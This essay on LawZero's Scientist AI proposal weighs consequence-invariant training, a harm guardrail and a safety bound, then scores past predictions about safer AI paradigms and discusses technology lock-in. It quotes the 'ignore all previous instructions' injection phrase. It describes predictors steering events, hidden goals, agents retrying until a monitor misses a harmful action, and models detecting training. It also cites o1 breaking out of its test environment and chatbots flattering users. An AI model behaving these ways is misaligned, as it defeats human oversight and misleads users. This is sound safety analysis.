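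One idea in the 2025 proposal for keeping the system from influencing events was to ask it only about a counterfactual world in which its answers had no effect. Such forecasts would be less accurate whenever people acted on them. In the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, the predictor instead learns to forecast the effects of its own answers, but training never rewards it for having those effects. The paper also makes the definitions precise enough to prove a result about safety, whereas the 2025 proposal contains no equations.

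### Claims and the facts behind them

The design starts with contextualization, which labels most text as something a source said, so that the predictor explains the text instead of imitating it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* suggests that this should also weaken a common attack on language models, in which someone hides the words "ignore all previous instructions" in a document, because the predictor would treat the instruction only as something somebody wrote.

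Labeling alone would train a system to predict what people say rather than what is true. So for each record of someone claiming X, training must include "X is true" as a possible explanation. A trained model called the Explainer supplies these hypotheses, and training favors probabilities for them that are consistent with each other and explain the whole dataset.

Suppose the predictor initially assigns a 50% probability to the heart-failure drug working. The manufacturer would announce success 90% of the time if the drug worked and 60% of the time if it didn't, so an announcement of success raises the probability only to 60%. An independent laboratory would report success 80% of the time if the drug worked and 10% of the time if it didn't, so a report of success then raises the probability to 92%.

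The predictor can use this hypothesis to forecast a new trial. If trials succeed 80% of the time for drugs that work and 5% of the time for drugs that don't, the forecast is 0.92 × 0.8 + 0.08 × 0.05, or about 74%. A cardiologist who disagrees with the forecast can see which number to dispute.

The predictor might learn to treat "X is true" as meaning something like "respectable people say X." Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the literal meaning because a single fact can explain measurements, translations and claims by many unrelated authors, while the alternative needs a separate explanation for each. That argument is weakest where nearly everyone makes the same mistake and no measurement contradicts them. Bengio and colleagues also propose checking whether the predictor's answers stay consistent when researchers paraphrase a statement, translate it or ask about its opposite.

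### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even a system that only makes predictions can learn to steer events. Suppose a newspaper publishes a predictor's estimate of the chance that a certain bank will fail this month. An estimate of 10% would be accurate because most depositors would stay, and an estimate of 99% would also be accurate because they would rush to withdraw their money.

Suppose that training continues after release and scores each forecast against what happened, using the −log p penalty from language-model pretraining. The average penalty is 0.33 for forecasting 10% but only 0.06 for forecasting 99%, because the resulting bank run makes the outcome more predictable. Training would therefore favor the forecast that destroys the bank, even though nobody gave the predictor a goal involving banks.

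Consequence-invariant training removes this feedback. The predictor learns from a dataset that is fixed before release, so what later happens to the bank can't affect the predictor's score. If the outcome enters a future dataset, the next predictor learns to explain it like any other record.

The predictor can still estimate how likely the bank is to fail if the newspaper publishes 10%, and how likely if it publishes 99%. Both forecasts would come true, so something has to choose between them. In this design, readable code outside the predictor chooses by a rule that people have audited, such as publishing the consistent forecast that does the least harm. Here it would publish 10%.

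The rule also restricts developers. If a company released five versions and kept the one whose forecasts led to the best results, it would be selecting a predictor for its consequences. Companies often choose products this way, so following the rule would take discipline.

Bengio and colleagues define consequence invariance mathematically by shuffling possible futures. A shuffle must leave the past unchanged and preserve the probabilities the predictor started with. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its shuffled counterpart the same way.

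In their example, a marker moves one step left or right along a number line. People react to the forecast, so if the predictor publishes a chance between 25% and 75% that the marker will step right, that becomes the real chance. A predictor that steered the marker toward +10 would forecast 75% at both +3 and −3. But swapping left and right changes nothing about the past, so a consequence-invariant predictor must give mirrored forecasts. If it forecasts 75% at +3, it must forecast 25% at −3, which pushes the marker away from +10.

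This protection has limits. The rule doesn't exclude steering toward 0, because that behavior stays the same when the number line is reflected. Real situations may also have fewer useful symmetries than a number line. The paper requires the property only of the training process, since a partly trained predictor will make asymmetric errors anyway. Outsiders would find the property hard to verify from the system's behavior.

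### The guardrail

Honest answers can still be dangerous. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%. Before releasing that number, the surrounding code queries the predictor for the probability that the release would cause a harm on the designers' list. The estimate is 30%, so the code withholds the prediction.

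The paper measures added risk in log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). If the risk would be 1% without an answer and 30% with one, the log-odds rise from −4.6 to −0.8, an increase of about 3.7. The guardrail withholds any answer whose increase reaches a threshold, α, which might be 0.1.

An answer that adds 0.05 would pass, but if the effects simply accumulated, 100 such answers would raise a 1% risk to 60%. Designers therefore also need a deployment-wide limit, which the paper calls A_safe. The guardrail is also designed as if silence were safe, which may be wrong when a doctor needs an answer in an emergency.

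### The safety bound

The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

ν_t{*Q* : *Q* is dangerous} ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The quantities have these meanings:

- *Q* is a predictor, and ν_t gives the probability of each predictor that training might have produced by step *t*. Chance plays a part because, for example, the network starts with random numbers.
- A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a harmful event, *H*, by more than A_safe, compared with withholding every answer. Designers choose both *H* and A_safe.
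- A loss band is a group of predictors with similar scores on the training objective. The score measures their distance from the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the starting assumptions and the full dataset.
- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training.
- C_bad is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within any band.

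If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof is only a few lines long, but showing that the two numbers are small is hard, and nobody can currently calculate either.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small by imagining a predictor that acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To seriously harm 100 healthy users, it might have to wrongly approve 100 harmful messages to each of them, or 10,000 in total. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000.

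The paper offers that figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But one flaw could cause all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a million had learned a concept of harm that left out slow psychological damage, R_shell would be at least about one in a million for that band, however many errors the harm required. R_shell is also hard to measure directly. Untrained networks almost never predict well by luck, so researchers can't sample a few million of them and count the dangerous ones among the good predictors.

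The wider safety case depends on several assumptions:

- Dangerous predictors are rare in every loss band before training.
- Training doesn't happen to concentrate on them.
- No training signal depends on the consequences of the predictor's answers.
- Nobody has rigged the starting assumptions or the data so that honest answers lead to harm.
- An ideal predictor behind the same guardrail would keep the total added risk below A_safe.

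Some of these assumptions can be tested. Researchers could train many predictors independently and search for dangerous ones with similar scores. They could also check whether signals available to the training process, such as gradients, reveal which predictors are dangerous. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that they are rare, but failing to find any wouldn't prove it.

The bound doesn't cover deliberate misuse, adversarial questions, interactions between several predictors, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also measures danger by the Bayesian posterior instead of by real-world outcomes. If the dataset contains no evidence that a certain chemical is explosive, even a perfect predictor could rate a fatal experiment as safe.

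### Turning a predictor into an agent

People will probably build agents from the predictor, as critics have said since the debate over "tool AI." Bengio himself described how in an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said an honest predictor can estimate the probability that an action will achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal, so a program could loop over possible actions and pick the best, as in the drug-trial example. Bengio said he was extending the mathematics to give such agents similar guarantees, but the bound in the 2026 paper doesn't cover them.

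Readable goals in a program are an improvement over hidden goals in a network. But the program would search for actions with high estimates, so like any planner, it would tend to choose actions whose estimates are too high. Suppose 1,000 plans each have a 50% chance of success, and the predictor's estimates are off by up to ten percentage points in either direction. The highest estimate will probably be near 60%, purely because of error. If the program also requires a low estimate of harm, it will tend to favor plans whose harm the predictor underestimates.

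The main intuition behind the safety bound is that scattered mistakes are fairly harmless because they would have to line up by chance to cause harm. A search undermines this because it can select the mistakes that work together. A predictor that is safe when a cardiologist asks it ten questions may therefore not be safe inside a program that queries it ten million times.

### Goals inside the predictor

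Some critics expect problems even without such a program. A commenter on the forum post sharing the 2025 proposal *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* thinks that a powerful predictor would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that something equivalent to persistent goals could then arise wherever its world model doesn't match reality. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* also expects the design to run into the same kinds of alignment failure as agents.

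LawZero's overview, *The Scientist AI*, compares the ideal predictor to the laws of physics, which make an apple fall the same way no matter who is underneath. Unlike those laws, a neural network predictor is made by adjusting billions of numbers until it can predict people. To predict a chess player or a fraudster well, the network must represent planning, and the machinery it uses to do this might end up shaping its own answers.

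The 2026 paper's reply doesn't depend on where a goal comes from. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to underestimate danger repeatedly and in a coordinated way. Those errors would raise its training loss, and training wouldn't reward the harm. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out. When it uses the Explainer, it has to put its hypotheses into words and give them consistent probabilities.

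This is a good reason to expect fewer hidden goals than in a system trained to get results. It is weaker evidence that there will be none, because a single internal goal would coordinate all the errors. It therefore matters how often training produces such a goal by accident, which is one of the things C_bad is supposed to limit. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the network may hold beliefs it can't express as statements, so readers of its explanations could miss them.

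### Competition from agents

Agents can do work that a predictor can only advise on, so customers may prefer agents even if they are less safe. The 2026 paper responds that the complete system can still search databases, run code and use other tools, as long as the predictor doesn't learn from the effects of its answers. It also argues that the training data keeps all the information a language model would need, so a good predictor could in principle predict text equally well.

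Bengio told Wiblin that Scientist AI might even become more capable than current models, because its training aims at truth. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would then have a strong reason to invest in it. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps companies focused on small changes to their current methods. He found it plausible that a company falling behind might gamble on it.

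Consequence invariance rules out reinforcement learning on the real-world results of the predictor's own answers, so the design gives up one important source of ability. The predictor can still learn from mathematical proofs and completed experiments in its dataset. But an agent would probably keep an advantage at tasks such as negotiating contracts, where much of the skill may come from practice.

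### The missing experiments

No one has yet shown that consequence invariance works in a large trained system. In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed theoretical papers about Scientist AI but no results from a trained predictor. The one experiment it described used existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. The models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy.

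One of the disturbances imitated dropout, a training method, so the result suggests models might be able to notice when they are being trained. That supports Bengio's worry about relying on tests of current models, but it doesn't test his alternative. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

Researchers could run a less expensive early test by retraining an existing language model on contextualized data with the new objective. Bengio and colleagues consider this useful for comparison, although their own predictor wouldn't start from a language model. Researchers could also build small artificial markets in which forecasts affect prices, then compare predictors trained with and without feedback from those effects. If the supposedly invariant predictor, trained without feedback, still steered prices, that would be strong evidence against the design.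 If it didn't, the result would be encouraging but limited, since a small network may be unable to plan.

### Three uses for a predictor

The 2025 proposal suggests using Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents, as a tool for scientists and as a safer way to develop superintelligence. It also presents Scientist AI as a possible alternative to building powerful agents at all. It helps funders to separate three uses: replacing agents, monitoring them and doing research.

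#### Replacing agents

A replacement has the largest potential benefit, because it would keep the most dangerous systems from taking the lead. It also depends on the most conditions, because people would have to switch to the predictor and then not turn it back into a dangerous agent. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, training a frontier-scale version would cost billions of dollars, far more than LawZero's philanthropic funding. In the decision rule, a small grant for this purpose therefore has a tiny Δq, and *s* is also low if adding a planner is easy.

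#### Monitoring agents

A monitor can help while language models remain the dominant architecture. Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero's immediate goal is a tool that attaches to existing models, and that a completely new model is only a later possibility. Sam Ramadori, who helps run LawZero, told Patriquin that if everyone else's models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product, the team would celebrate.

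The value of a new monitor depends on whether it catches what existing monitors miss. Suppose a language-model monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and the predictor also misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. If they miss the same actions, the predictor adds nothing. The predictor may make different mistakes because it is trained differently, and researchers could measure the overlap long before anyone builds a frontier-scale predictor.

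An agent may also keep trying after a monitor rejects its action. If the monitor wrongly approves one harmful action in a thousand, an agent that submits 1,000 independent variations has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Stopping the agent after a few rejections would reduce this risk. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends surrounding the predictor with independent verification and operational controls, so that no single mistake is enough to cause harm.

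#### Doing research

As a research tool, the predictor could suggest hypotheses and identify the experiments most likely to distinguish them. Suppose two explanations of a drug's side effect are equally likely. A test that identifies the right one 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits of information on average, while a test that is right 60% of the time provides only 0.03 bits, so the first test is the better choice even if it costs ten times as much. An AI can calculate this without wanting the drug to succeed.

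To be worth using, a predictor would have to be more accurate than language models or easier to trust. It may be most useful where people can't easily check the answer, such as in judging whether a model is safe. A predictor that never learned from human approval would not have been rewarded for the hard-to-catch mistakes that worried Bowkis and colleagues, though it could still be wrong.

Bengio asked AI companies not to let untrusted systems design their successors. He and his colleagues propose using Scientist AI to help with that work instead. But a tool that can find the best experiments for alignment can also find the best ones for making AI more capable. A funder who supports this use should include the resulting acceleration of capabilities in *c*, and could reduce that acceleration by giving safety researchers access first.

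## How earlier predictions about safer paradigms turned out

A funder can check how similar claims have turned out before funding work based on one like Bengio's, that a predictor without goals would be safer than an agent. People have argued about which kind of AI would be safest since at least 2009, and enough time has passed to judge some of their predictions.

### How to score a prediction

People who call a paradigm safer usually make three claims: that it could become the leading paradigm, that it has certain safety properties, and that it will keep those properties as it becomes more capable. A forecaster can be right about one and wrong about another, so each claim should be judged separately. In the decision rule, the first claim bears on the chance that the paradigm comes first, the second determines the difference in risk, and the third corresponds to s.

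A fair score uses the forecaster's original wording and definitions. A claim is "untested" if it depends on a condition that never came about, as "a brain emulation would be kind" does, and "disputed" if informed people read the same events in opposite ways. No paradigm has reached transformative capability yet, so a verdict on leadership covers only which paradigm was ahead in December 2026. Advice gets no score because nobody can know what would have happened if people had chosen differently.

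### Emulation and brain-inspired AI

In an informal poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, the vast majority of workshop participants thought that whole brain emulation would be a safer route to AGI. *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (Salamon, 2011) gives three reasons why it might help. People already know a lot about human psychology, which would help them choose whom to copy. The copies could run fast and in large numbers, so they could monitor later, less human AI. They would also supply more thought per unit of computing power, so they could design that later AI from theory instead of by brute force.

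At another workshop, held over two days after the 2011 summit, the group's best guess was that "humanity should not accelerate WBE-related tech" (WBE is whole brain emulation). The deciding reason was that emulation research would probably bring superintelligence sooner, leaving less time to prepare. The group also thought the research might produce brain-inspired AI before emulation. It estimated a roughly 14% chance of a good outcome if AI built from scratch came first. A reader pointed out that the timing argument applied equally to ordinary AI research, and the Singularity Institute, which published the workshop's report, agreed.

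The two workshops don't contradict each other, since an emulation could be safe once built even if trying to build one is dangerous. But neither view can be checked against outcomes, because nobody has built an emulation or the kind of brain-inspired AI the participants had in mind. Since then, according to Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024), shorter estimates of the time until AGI have led some people to ask again whether they could speed emulation up enough for it to arrive before AGI.

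In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation in September 2014, Nick Bostrom ranked possible routes to superintelligence by how desirable they were, but didn't predict which would succeed first. He preferred a mathematical approach that works out intelligence from first principles, because it would force programmers to understand what they were doing. He considered brain-inspired AI and brute computing force less desirable, since either could succeed with "a less than full understanding" of the result. He thought it might be best of all to make people smarter first.

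Language models fit Bostrom's description of brute force fairly well. They could also be called brain-inspired, since they are neural networks that learn partly by reinforcement, and Bostrom lists both among the brain's principles. He ranked both routes low, so the label hardly matters. He was right that developers could get very far without understanding what they had built. But his example of brute force was genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution, and he didn't consider applying brute force to human writing.

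Bostrom's views on hardware, as *Superintelligence 27* summarizes them, have a similarly mixed record. He thought more computing power would make brute-force methods more likely, which it did. He also thought it would give small projects a better chance, which hasn't happened so far with the best language models.

In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) drew the expected safety of AI as a J-shaped curve. As a design becomes more like a brain, it first gets messier and harder to align. Safety then rises steeply as the design approaches a full copy of a brain, because the copy would inherit human values. AI built from scratch would not, so people would have to specify fairness and happiness in terms it could understand, which Eth called a Herculean task.

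Language models don't fit well on this curve, which is based on the assumption that human values can enter a machine only through a copied brain. Their design has little in common with a brain's, yet they can discuss fairness at length because they learned about it from text. Getting a machine to understand human values turned out to be much easier than Eth expected, although getting it to act on them reliably is still unsolved. Bostrom and Eth both compared their options carefully, but those options didn't clearly include the type of system that later took the lead.

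### Tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he wouldn't recommend donating to the institute. One of his objections was that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent. He distinguished agents from tools. Both calculate what action would maximize some quantity given the available data, but a tool shows the user the result, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, is a tool because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it.

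Programmers can usually write the second step either way, so Karnofsky argued that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work." Some people told him that developers would build agents anyway to gain power over rivals. He answered that it is conventional wisdom not to let a computer act in the world before testing it thoroughly. He argued that anyone reckless enough to ignore that would also ignore the institute's safety theories, so the remedy was to stop such people with security measures.

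Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the institute, replied that even displaying a plan is harder than it sounds. Suppose a program chooses whichever report would best achieve the user's goal, and a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program could report that death is certain and near, because if the patient then commits suicide, the disease is gone at no cost. Yudkowsky also pointed out that most software acts without asking, such as the programs that adjust a car's fuel mixture or place trades.

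Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, went further in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Branwen, 2016) and called reliance on tools a "highly unstable equilibrium." Part of the argument is economic. Suppose an AI takes one minute to propose an action and a person takes one minute to approve it. Removing the person halves the time. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the pair needs 1.1 minutes, and removing the person makes the process eleven times faster. The reviewer therefore slows the process by a larger factor as the AI gets faster. Reviewers may also stop improving the AI's decisions. In chess played by teams of humans and computers, people at first improved the computer's choices, but from around 2007 human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games.

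Branwen also argued that agents would be more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which experiments to run. An agent can always limit itself to answering questions, so with enough training it should never do worse than a tool.

Yudkowsky and Branwen were right that people would build agents. The first large language models were tools in Karnofsky's sense, since they returned text and a person decided what to do with it. But within weeks of OpenAI opening access to GPT-3 in June 2020, someone connected it to a command line and tried to make it run on its own. Companies later sold agents long before anyone could be very sure how they would behave, despite the conventional wisdom about testing.

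The forum post *Tools want to become agents* suggested a different mechanism. If someone asks a tool for the best plan, the plan should use every available resource, and the most powerful one may be the AI itself, so the tool would recommend turning itself into an agent. In practice, people thought of turning tools into agents without a tool recommending it.

Branwen's claim about intelligence was less accurate. Byrnes estimates that language models still get nearly all their competence from copying a fixed body of text. Reinforcement learning then added a lot, so the claim is partly right.

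Karnofsky also has some points in his favor. The same network can run as a chatbot or an agent, depending on the software around it. He hoped a tool could help make AI safe, and AI now contributes to safety research, though as an agent. He saw no reason for a tool to deceive its user, but chatbots that learned from human approval do flatter people. This looks like the behavior Yudkowsky warned about, in which a program chooses its reports for their effect. A defender of Karnofsky could reply that a system rewarded for its effect on users was never a tool by his definition.

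### Drexler's AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) described a future in which "agency is optional" and AI spreads as a growing collection of services. A translation service might contain more knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry than any person has, and use all of it only to translate. Each job would end once the document was translated, so long-term plans would not help the service.

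Drexler expected the development of new services to be a service itself. People would automate AI research one task at a time, and progress would accelerate without any single agent rewriting itself. General-purpose agents would then arrive in a world that already had superhuman services, and he concluded that "AGI agents offer no compelling value." But he warned that services could help people build dangerous agents and could empower bad actors.

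Drexler's forecast about research looks good, because AI's growing role in it is spread across organizations and their many AI systems. He was less accurate about the form AI services would take. He expected broad ability to come from coordinating narrower systems, but today a single model can translate, write programs and answer medical questions. In 2023 he judged that his general model still fit well, but acknowledged that language models had made general agents easier to achieve than he had thought.

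People disagree about whether those agents have compelling value. Customers pay for them, and an agent that earns money with little supervision is obviously useful to someone who mainly wants money. But today's agents mostly work on tasks that people assign, which Drexler's model allows. He was arguing against a single agent that keeps rewriting itself, which nobody has built.

The forecast came with advice to shift AI research toward automating research and development. A funder who took that advice because services seemed safer would also have sped up AI as a whole. The decision rule includes this effect in c.

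### Pure text predictors

By 2022 some people hoped that language models could remain pure text predictors. They thought a model trained only to predict the next token would be "myopic", meaning it would have no reason to deceive anyone for a later benefit. People could ask it to continue a text in which careful researchers solve a problem, and use the result. In their view, reinforcement learning from human feedback undermined a good plan.

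Paul Christiano, who had worked on that method at OpenAI, disagreed. The plan could work only if nobody thought of using reinforcement learning on language models, or if everyone who thought of it refrained. Christiano had talked to many people at OpenAI before starting the work, and considered that outcome "never remotely plausible." He also corrected a story that OpenAI had chosen text prediction for safety reasons. Google researchers invented the transformer for ordinary language processing, and Alec Radford's work on pretraining at OpenAI was unrelated to alignment. The person who had told the story checked and withdrew it.

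Christiano also argued that an untuned model is no more myopic than a tuned one in the sense that matters for deception. People who write usually plan ahead, so a network that imitates them may learn to plan as well. In a later note, Branwen was struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents through prediction alone.

This hope was partly regret, since OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT with human feedback when Christiano replied. Nadav Brandes's similar hope in 2023 was a forecast, and it had failed by the end of 2024. Christiano was right about what developers would do. The stronger claim, that nothing could have stopped them, is about what would have happened under different circumstances, which nobody observed.

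People who agreed that predictors were safer than agents could still draw opposite conclusions about which to favor. *LLMs as a planning overhang* considers whether to speed up the development of agents and slow down that of tool-like language models. If agents are coming anyway, every improvement in a harmless planner adds to the planning skill that the first dangerous agent can use. It might then be better for agents to arrive early, while that skill is still limited.

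### The results

Leike predicted in 2022 that language models would be safer than agents trained on games. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini predicted in 2023 that agents with goals written in English would lower the risk of catastrophe.

| Prediction | Leadership | Properties | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 workshop: work on emulation may bring brain-inspired AI first | Untested | Untested | Untested |
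| Karnofsky, 2012: advanced AI will normally be a tool | Wrong so far | Disputed | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 2012: tools are neither the obvious choice nor easy to make safe | Right so far | Disputed | No claim |
| Bostrom, 2014: brute force can succeed without understanding, so it is less safe | No claim | Partly right | No claim |
| Branwen, 2016: agents will displace tools and be more intelligent | Right so far | Partly right | Right |
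| Drexler, 2019: services will come first and make general agents unnecessary | Partly right | Partly right | Disputed |
| Leike, 2022: language models know human values | Right so far | Right | Disputed |
| Text predictors, 2022–2023: they have no long-term aims and can stay that way | Right so far | Disputed | Wrong |
| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023: agents with readable goals are safer | Right so far | Partly right | Disputed |

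The last column is the most useful to a funder. Five of the hopeful predictions depended on a safety advantage lasting: Karnofsky's, Drexler's, Leike's, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's, and the one about text predictors. Two of these were wrong and three are disputed. Branwen correctly predicted that an advantage would disappear.

The dispute over the predictions by Leike and by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini is about whether improved audits or the incidents of 2026 are better evidence about future models. The leadership column overstates the foresight of the later forecasters, because all three predictions that bet on language models date from 2022 or 2023, when language models were already ahead.

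### Why the record is weak evidence

These predictions aren't a random sample. People remember them because they started arguments or because later events made them look foolish or wise. Suppose 40 of 100 predictions came true, and people still discuss half of the failures but only a quarter of the successes. That leaves 30 failures and 10 successes, so the success rate would look like 25% instead of 40%. The bias can also go the other way, since forecasters like to publicize their successes.

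The cases aren't independent either. Most of the verdicts depend on people having turned language models into agents, so the nine predictions provide much less information than nine separate tests would. If customers had found agents useless, Karnofsky and Drexler would look far-sighted, and Branwen would look wrong.

Both sides can also cite the same events as evidence. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites OpenAI's o1 model breaking out of its test environment to fix a broken test as evidence that AI gets more driven as training makes it more effective. Someone who shares Drexler's view could describe the same system as a bounded service with a security flaw, since it was working on the task people had given it.

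A forecaster can prevent some arguments about whether a prediction came true by naming a measurement in advance. For example, "Tools will remain the norm" could be replaced with "In 2029, a person will approve at least half of the purchases, messages and code changes that AI systems propose at the ten largest banks", which could be shown to be false.

### Whether people favor their own paradigm

Some people who compare paradigms clearly have a stake in the one they favor. Leike worked at OpenAI when he argued that language models were the safer path, LeCun and Bengio each recommend a design of their own, and Christiano was defending a method he had helped develop. Anders Sandberg co-wrote the report *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) and co-hosted a 2024 workshop on speeding up emulation.

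But Bostrom, the report's other author, warned in 2014 that work on emulation would probably spill over into brain-inspired AI, which he liked less. Byrnes studies brain-like AI and considers it more dangerous than language models. Karnofsky had no AI paradigm of his own to promote. The list is too short to measure whether people are biased toward the paradigms they work on. Those who do favor their own paradigm may have chosen to work on it because they already thought it was the safest.

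A funder can still discount praise from insiders. Suppose researchers would call their own paradigm safer 90% of the time if it really were, and 70% of the time if it weren't. A funder who thinks the paradigm is 50% likely to be safer should raise that to only about 56% after hearing a researcher call it safer, but lower it to 25% after hearing one call it more dangerous. Warnings like those from Byrnes and Bostrom therefore deserve more weight than endorsements, although they can be mistaken.

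### How much confidence a new claim deserves

A funder can use this record to choose a starting value for s. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the actual results. If all three disputed cases count as failures, the five hopeful predictions give 1/7, or 14%. If all three count as successes, they give 4/7, or 57%. If the five are really one failure counted five times, the estimate is 1/3. A third is a reasonable starting value, as long as the funder remembers how wide the range is. In the earlier example, lowering s from 0.5 to 1/3 reduces the benefit from 0.001 to about 0.0007.

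Claims about a paradigm's properties deserve more confidence when people can already test them. Leike could check in 2022 that language models knew a lot about human values, but nobody could check whether an emulation would be kind. *Superintelligence 27* comments on Bostrom's chapter, which relies on many detailed lines of reasoning, and warns about brittle arguments. If an argument has five independent steps that are each 80% likely to hold, the chance that all five hold is only 33%.

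The most important question for an advocate is what would keep developers from giving up the safety property to get a more useful system. Karnofsky relied on ordinary caution, Drexler thought there would be little reason to build general agents, and the hope for text predictors depended on developers holding back. None of this stopped companies from building agents once agents were more useful. A stronger safeguard would be for the system to work worse without the property, as it might if a model needs readable text to get through a long argument. Scientist AI doesn't yet have that safeguard, because turning it into an agent would make it more useful, so an estimate of a third may be too high for that design.

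## Past attempts to steer which technology wins

Knowing which paradigm is safer helps only if somebody can change which one leads. The decision rule represents that possibility as Δq, and much of the evidence about it comes from attempts by governments, armies and scientists to steer other technologies. Some of these attempts shaped an industry for decades, but at least one cost about $400 million and changed very little.

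### Why an early lead can last

Many technologies get better as more people use them, because users find the faults and manufacturers learn to build more cheaply. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed that competition between two such technologies can end in lock-in, where chance events put one so far ahead that the other never recovers, even if it would have been better in the long run.

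Suppose customers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them prefer A, valuing it at 10 and B at 7, and the other half have the opposite tastes. Each earlier sale of a technology adds 1 to its value for everyone. While sales are close, customers follow their own tastes, so A's lead rises or falls by one at random with each sale. Once A is four sales ahead, even people who prefer B get more from A (7 + 4 = 11, against 10), and everyone buys A from then on. Likewise, if B gets four ahead, everyone buys B. On average, one technology reaches this lead after 16 customers.

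*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a guide to the mathematics, treats technology A's sales lead over B as a random walk that stops when it hits a barrier on either side. If a technology wins by getting four sales ahead, A's chance of winning is (lead + 4) / 8. That is 50% at the start and 75% once A is two sales ahead, which could happen for a reason as minor as a salesman catching an earlier train.

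Suppose a government wants B to win and pays each new buyer just enough to make someone who prefers A choose B. If it starts before anyone has bought, it spends 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 units in total, after which B keeps its lead without help. If A is already four buyers ahead, the first payment has to be 7 and the total is 28. If A is 20 ahead, the total is 276. A subsidy that is too small has no effect. With A 20 ahead, a payment of 10 wouldn't change any purchases, because even people who prefer B would need 17 to choose it.

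In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) models competition between technologies that become more beneficial as their use spreads. He warns that a government trying to keep two of them in balance has little room for error, because small subsidies do nothing and large ones drive out the leader. If the government has a clear favorite, he recommends supporting it from the outset. But he adds that it can be hard to know how good a technology will eventually become, and that exploring many of them is expensive. Lock-in isn't inevitable, because two technologies can share a market if the benefits of wider use level off.

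A funder who arrives late can't assume that half the money buys half the Δq. But a small grant isn't necessarily worthless, because nobody knows exactly what the threshold is. If it were equally likely to be anything up to $10 billion, a $10 million grant would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being enough.

### How strong is the evidence for lock-in?

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, whose layout Christopher Sholes chose in 1873 to stop typewriters from jamming. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) dispute that story and doubt the larger claim that markets get locked in to inferior technologies. They agree that past choices have lasting effects, but argue that these effects are often harmless or that the choice looks bad only in hindsight. In their view, markets have failed only if people could have known about a better option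 and switched to it, but didn't.

Liebowitz and Margolis think a worse technology rarely wins when a better one is known, because anyone who knows which is better can profit from promoting it. In an example of Arthur's, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from technology B, although B becomes better once enough people use it. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that with 100 adopters, B's owner could profitably spend up to 2,090 on attracting early ones, while A's owner could spend only 1,450, so B's owner should be able to outbid A's.

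Their main case is home video. Sony launched its Betamax recorder in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The rival VHS format used a larger cassette, which held more tape. When RCA began selling a four-hour VHS machine for $1,000 in 1977, Zenith cut the price of its Betamax to $996. But buyers wanted the longer playing time, and VHS outsold Betamax within months despite Sony's head start. In *Path Dependence* (1998), the two economists conclude that claims of lock-in to inferior products lack empirical support in private markets, though less is known outside them. Paul David, who made the keyboard story famous, defended the idea in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*.

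The criticism applies better to performance than to safety. A startup whose AI works better can raise money, offer low prices and recover the cost later. If its advantage is instead a lower risk of catastrophe, most of the benefit goes to people who never buy the AI, and the startup can't charge them. So a safer paradigm could lose even in a market that reliably picks the better product.

### Five attempts at steering

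#### Military procurement: light-water reactors

Engineers have designed nuclear reactors cooled by ordinary ("light") water, heavy water, gas and liquid sodium. The US Navy chose light water for its submarines, partly because such reactors are compact, and its first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955. The government wanted a civilian power plant quickly, so it adapted a reactor the Navy had designed for an aircraft carrier, as Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design* recounts. The plant, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, was running less than four years after construction began. The engineer who led the work later directed the government's reactor development division.

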